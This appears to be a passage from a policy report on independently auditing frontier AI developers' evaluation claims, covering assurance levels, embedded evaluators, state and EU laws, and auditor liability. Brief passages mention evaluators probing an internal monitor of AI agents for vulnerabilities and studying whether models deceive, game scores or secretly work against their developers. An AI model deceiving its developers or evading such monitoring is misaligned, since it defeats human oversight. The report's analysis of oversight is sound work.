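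*Frontier AI Auditing*, which has more than 40 authors, is the most detailed plan for such audits among the works discussed here. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a review of public documents or a test of the public product alone would not qualify.

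Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions over the internet, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
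| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; interviews with staff | Cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system or decision | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
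| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 auditor would usually miss selective reporting, because she relies heavily on what the company tells her. Level 2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and read some of the logs, so they can find cherry-picked results. But they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They would therefore probably catch a developer that carelessly left traces of unreported runs in its logs, but miss one that kept those runs out of the logs.

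Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, provided significant investment began soon.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, a developer's best-known product may have good safeguards while its staff use a more capable model without them. The auditor would need records of computing power and internal decisions to learn that the second model existed. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it was withholding, as financial auditors may do.

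The plan's independence rules resemble the Gujarat remedies. Auditors' pay should not depend on their findings, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators that would gain influence if audits became normal. That is a reason to want other estimates of the plan's costs and benefits, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

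### What outside evaluators checked in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no better access than ordinary users. The evaluators' assessments were also one-off and rarely covered how a company made its decisions.

METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For the review, published in October 2025, it received the unredacted report, a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first level 1 audits. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with access to the unredacted text. Two months later it published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"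 section* lists the non-public evidence, which included five passages withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Almost all this evidence came from Anthropic. A reviewer can use such evidence to judge whether the company's argument is coherent and whether the redactions hide something important, but she has to trust most of the test results behind it.

METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. For a broader risk report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days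 at OpenAI, which had initially allowed two.

Government programmes also leave developers with a lot of control over which results the government sees. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could choose whether to share the results with government institutes. So a developer could share a good result and withhold a bad one, even though the tester was independent.

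METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A developer therefore can't threaten to withhold payment, but it can refuse access next time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside auditing.

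Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

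METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A company with one strict evaluator could still get favourable publicity from several others that need its permission to publish.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding than an auditor in Gujarat who risked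 a single client's fee.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of its researchers' own resources, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms vary:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, Mowshowitz reports.
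- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones.
- Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December. It will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and for gaming of scores, and can read a large number of old transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
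- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than auditing.

Transluce's pilot is the closest of the four to an audit of evaluation results, because its staff can compare OpenAI's tests with the transcripts behind them. But OpenAI selects the evaluations they may review and decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

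Many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026; reposted by HeadTopics, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would probably have deterred someone like the Hamaoka whistleblower. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

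### Secrecy and cost

Developers object to deep access mainly because outsiders could leak valuable secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A leak could also endanger the public, because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a report on how to defeat those safeguards could help criminals.

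Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict conditions. Evaluators can work on monitored company laptops, sign confidentiality agreements and divide the work so that few people see everything. Anthropic's arrangement suggests that such precautions are workable, since METR has broad access without seeing customer data or the models' design. Some risk remains, but a company that already gives many employees this access adds relatively little risk by admitting six vetted outsiders.

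Redactions are harder to settle, because the company may want to hide the evidence that would convince readers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, which attackers could use before it is fixed, but less reasonable for a false score, where it mainly benefits the developer. A fixed deadline would protect users while a security hole is being fixed, without letting a company postpone publication indefinitely.

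The cost of audits is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, while even the most demanding audits would cost an estimated several million. The larger burden may be the time engineers spend explaining systems and finding records, and any delay to a release. Both would affect a smaller developer more.

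A developer that accepts these costs alone may also fall behind rivals that refuse audits, which Brundage and colleagues see as a reason for wide participation. But qualified auditors are scarce, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other experts contribute if they disclose their holdings.

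## Legal responsibility for false AI evaluation results

In December 2026, no American law in force required an AI developer to have its evaluation results audited. California already let its attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that misstated catastrophic risks. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law would also require yearly audits from 2028. None of these laws settles who has to pay when an auditor approves a false result.

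The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The table compares these laws with two California laws on auditors, the EU's AI Act and a voluntary accord.

| Law | Who is covered | Statement or record | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start date | Known penalties by early December 2026 |
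|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; penalties for large ones only | Statements about catastrophic risk; summaries of test results | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
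| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits and penalties for large ones only | The same, plus an audit report | An auditor the developer hires; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state approval | Applications and audit reports | A state agency | Loss of approval | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028 | Not yet in force |
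| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Audit reports and supporting documents | A state agency | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Required evaluations; information given to the European Commission | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines from 2 August 2026 | None |
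| White House accord | Six companies | Promises of internal controls and outside audits | An external auditor | None | 29 September 2026 | Not enforceable |

### What a developer may not misstate

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misstating how they follow their safety framework, which describes how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them.

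A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless belief is therefore no defence. A developer that sincerely reports that 2% of its model's answers were unsafe might still break the law if it never checked whether its automatic grader had missed half of the unsafe ones.

Publishing a true figure can also break the law if it misleads. If a developer tested eight times whether a model can help make a biological weapon and published only the lowest score, the attorney general could argue that the system card misleads readers about the risk. Covering misleading figures is an advantage, because a company like Chubu Electric might have been able to avoid a law that covers only false entries.

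The attorney general would also have to show that the misstatement was material, which the act doesn't define. The obvious measure is the developer's own threshold. If its framework calls for new safeguards at a score of 50%, reporting 30% when the usual score is 55% is clearly material, while reporting 2% instead of 4% probably isn't. A developer with vague thresholds is therefore harder to sue. The act also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a second reason to keep their thresholds vague.

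The clause covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The clause would not have covered Meta's customised entry on the chatbot leaderboard or an inflated claim about medical accuracy.

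A smaller frontier developer can break the clause without paying a penalty, because the penalty provision applies only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money but has little revenue yet counts as a smaller developer.

Evidence of false results may be hard to find. The act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, for example in a system card. If they redact a document, they must keep the unredacted version for five years. But the act doesn't require them to keep their test transcripts, which are the best evidence of whether a summary is true.

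### How much the penalties deter

California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they added the exemption for good-faith statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes.

Suppose a false result lets a developer release a model a week earlier, and the extra week is worth $20 million. If the developer has a 40% chance of being caught and penalised, the penalty would have to be $50 million to cancel the gain. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, that would take 50 violations. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a false score that appears in five places in a system card might be one violation or five.

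New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first, so this maximum applies only to a developer that has already been caught once. EU fines can be much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to €600 million. The European Commission can impose such a fine if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the act, which include evaluating the most powerful models. It can also fine a developer that answers a request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material, or that refuses access to a model the Commission wants to test. Access to the model gives the Commission a way to check the developer's results, which California's attorney general lacks, provided the Commission has staff who can run the tests.

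Penalties for false statements may also lead developers to disclose less. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether developers would say less about catastrophic risk. One argued that the penalty does more good than harm if developers have to publish enough detail, and thought that SB 53 probably requires this. Whether it does depends on how much detail a "summary" needs. A developer can summarise a test without giving the number of attempts per task or describing the harness, and so avoid the risk of a penalty for misstating them.

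New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act goes further than California's law in one respect, by giving oversight to a specialised regulator, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as an office within the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act has a false-statement clause like California's. However, it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

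Someone harmed by a model can't collect these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them, while California's has no express bar but lets only the attorney general seek the penalties. Victims would have to sue under ordinary negligence law, which the California and Illinois acts leave in place.

### The annual audit in Illinois

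Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor must have people with expertise in frontier model safety, and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The lead auditor must sign a report describing the methods used and any material deviations from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the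 state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

It is unclear whether the auditor has to check any test results. The audit covers compliance with a whole section of the act, including that section's ban on misleading statements. On a literal reading, the auditor therefore has to consider whether the published results are misleading. Morrison Foerster describes the task more narrowly, as checking compliance with the framework requirements. On that reading, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests it had promised without comparing any scores with their transcripts.

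The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy materials or keep them. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who leaves without copies can't later prove what the logs contained. If the developer rewrote its records after the visit, as Chubu did during its regulator's inquiry, the auditor would have nothing to compare them with. It would also be hard to establish whether an auditor who got it wrong had been careless or deceived.

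The state sees little more of the report than the public does. The developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the act entitles the attorney general only to the redacted version. An official who suspects that the redactions hide a false result would have to obtain the full report through an investigation.

The act also leaves the auditor dependent on the developer for future work. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the following year, as plants in Gujarat could under the old rules. The audit rules do not require a developer to disclose that an earlier auditor resigned or refused to sign, so a developer could try several firms, as investigators say Vale did before the Brumadinho collapse.

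Employees could tell an auditor about tests that were never logged, but the act gives them little protection if they do. It protects safety staff who report a danger or a violation to a state agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and does not mention the auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law may cover some disclosures to an auditor. The lack of clear protection matters because two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they were dismissed over their contacts with outside evaluators.

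California's SB 53 has a similar list, but makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues only has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, so an outside evaluator's staff can't rely on them.

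### California's rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an "independent verification organization". The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider matters such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports.

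The other law, California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), is stricter. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must disclose important gaps in the evidence or access they received, and keep the documents behind their conclusions for ten years. So a firm that wanted to use one audit in both states would have to persuade the developer not to use its right under the Illinois law to forbid copying.

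California's AB 1405 bars any financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. This seems broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests. Under the Illinois ban, Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might be able to argue that a partnership is not a financial interest in the other company, but that would be harder to argue under California's wording. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating systems they helped to design.

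An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker and bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Brundage and colleagues had recommended cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. California kept one for people moving from a developer to an auditor, who must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had material responsibility.

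If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets a chance to correct the problem. The act sets no fine. The state passes complaints about licensed accountants to the accountancy board, which investigates them under its own procedures.

Other governments may copy parts of this system. DLA Piper describes a proposal for the federal government to license verification organizations that large developers would have to hire, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea.

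### Voluntary promises and advertising law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a weaker commitment on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord, which AP described as an agreement to "self-police", provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks it owes no penalty.

Breaking a public promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has often treated broken promises as deception, for example when a company ignores its own privacy policy. It could try the same argument against an AI developer that advertised an outside audit and never had one.

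The nearest precedents for a false evaluation result also come from consumer protection. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised that its product produced severe hallucinations in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, and the attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it uses such measures in advertising, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

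In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent tests found only 53% on general writing, barely better than chance. The settlement bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. SB 53 has no equivalent duty to keep evidence, although it deals with far more dangerous products. Workado paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates the settlement.

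Both companies had allegedly exaggerated how well a product worked, which harms the people who buy it. A developer that understates a model's ability to help with cyberattacks mainly endangers people who aren't its customers. A regulator would have to argue that the developer's claim influenced buyers, which would be easier to show for a bank choosing software than for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals. Investors may have a simpler case, as they did against Vale, because a hidden danger that delays a product affects the company's value.

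### If an auditor approves a false result

Suppose that in 2028 a developer runs eight tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons, reports the lowest score and keeps the other seven runs out of its main log. An auditor it hired under the Illinois law reads the log, doesn't ask about missing runs and reports that the developer has substantially complied. A year later a criminal uses the model to make a pathogen that kills people.

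The developer has the weakest position. It knew about the seven runs, so it can't claim to have acted in good faith, and Illinois could seek a penalty. The victims could sue it for negligence and would have good evidence if the runs came to light. The audit would not protect a developer that had deceived the auditor, but one that had made an honest mistake could use the audit as evidence that it had been careful. In California, GovBuddy's text of SB 813 gives developers an incentive to hire auditors by making an audit under a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm.

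The auditor's liability is less clear. The Illinois provisions on audits and penalties neither penalize a careless auditor nor grant one immunity. In California, an approved auditor could lose its designation or registration. Under SB 813, nobody becomes liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards, but claims on other grounds remain possible. Victims would have to rely on the general rule that someone who carelessly performs a safety service for a client can be liable for injuries to third parties.

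The victims would then have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented the deaths. This is harder than at Brumadinho, because a Brazilian mine has to stop using a dam without a stability declaration, while the Illinois law lets a developer keep selling a model after an unfavorable audit. The victims would have to show that the developer, its customers or the attorney general would have reacted to such an audit. Timing can also defeat the claim. Audits are yearly, so a developer may release a model in February that the auditor first examines in December. That audit can't have caused an attack in June.

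Government testers are the least likely to pay damages. The US government tests models at an institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under *Berkovitz*, victims could usually sue only if its staff had ignored a specific instruction, and an agency that designs its own tests can avoid writing such instructions. If a private company tests for the government, as Scale AI agreed to do in 2025, victims of its negligence would have to sue the company itself, because the Federal Tort Claims Act covers the negligence of government employees but not of independent contractors.

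In Britain, courts rarely make a public body pay for failing to prevent harm by someone else. The UK AI Security Institute would be more likely to be held liable if it declared a model safe and others relied on that than if it only published its findings. Claims against the European Commission go to the EU's own courts, where victims must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them.

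A developer can cite a reassuring government test result as evidence that it took reasonable care, while the government that produced the result owes the victims nothing. Institutes therefore have a reason to publish the conditions of each test, including the model version and any records the developer withheld.

### Auditor liability in a small market

The best argument for making auditors liable is that the existing sanctions are too weak. Suppose an auditor has eight clients, each worth $1 million in future profit. It would lose one client by refusing to approve that developer's results, and all eight if it were removed from the register. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught and removed for approving a false result, approving it would cost $800,000 on average, less than the $1 million it would lose by refusing.

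The threat of removal is even weaker in a small market. If only three or four firms can do the work, removing one might leave developers unable to get the audit that Illinois requires, so officials may hesitate. If they removed a careless auditor only half the time, its expected cost of approval would fall to $400,000. Courts do not have to worry about a shortage of auditors. If the auditor also owed $10 million in damages whenever it was caught, its expected cost would rise to $1.4 million, and refusing would be cheaper.

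The need to compensate victims is a much weaker argument for holding evaluators liable here than it was in the PIP case, where the manufacturer had collapsed. A large AI developer is usually far richer than the non-profits and small firms that evaluate its models. Even under joint and several liability, victims would gain little from suing an evaluator with $5 million in assets over a loss of $1 billion. The size of the loss also wouldn't make the evaluator more careful, because it can lose no more than it owns.

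Opponents of liability can point out that the possible damages far exceed the fees, as with dams. An insurer could spread that risk, but insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and would have little reason to continue if it could owe millions in damages. The work might then go to large accounting and consulting firms, which can bear the risk but often do other business with developers.

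Courts would also struggle to decide what a careful auditor should have done. The Illinois act refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and AB 1405 refers to recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but Brundage and colleagues write that standards for this work are only beginning to develop. An auditor who can't tell what the law requires may fill the report with disclaimers. Some disclaimers are useful, and AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose what they could not examine, but a long enough list of gaps would leave readers with no assurance.

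Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that would protect good-faith auditing from liability, but only if the auditor followed established practice. They want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable. They also recommend a non-profit body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

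A law protecting auditors from liability would need specific conditions to work. It could cover auditors who obtained the complete logs directly from the developer's systems, chose their own sample and reran some of the tests. If they were still deceived, they would owe nothing. An auditor who read only the summaries would be liable for negligence, perhaps up to ten times the audit fee, and one who knowingly approved a false result would be liable without a cap. The developer would have to grant this access, so the legislature would also need to limit the developer's right to forbid copying.
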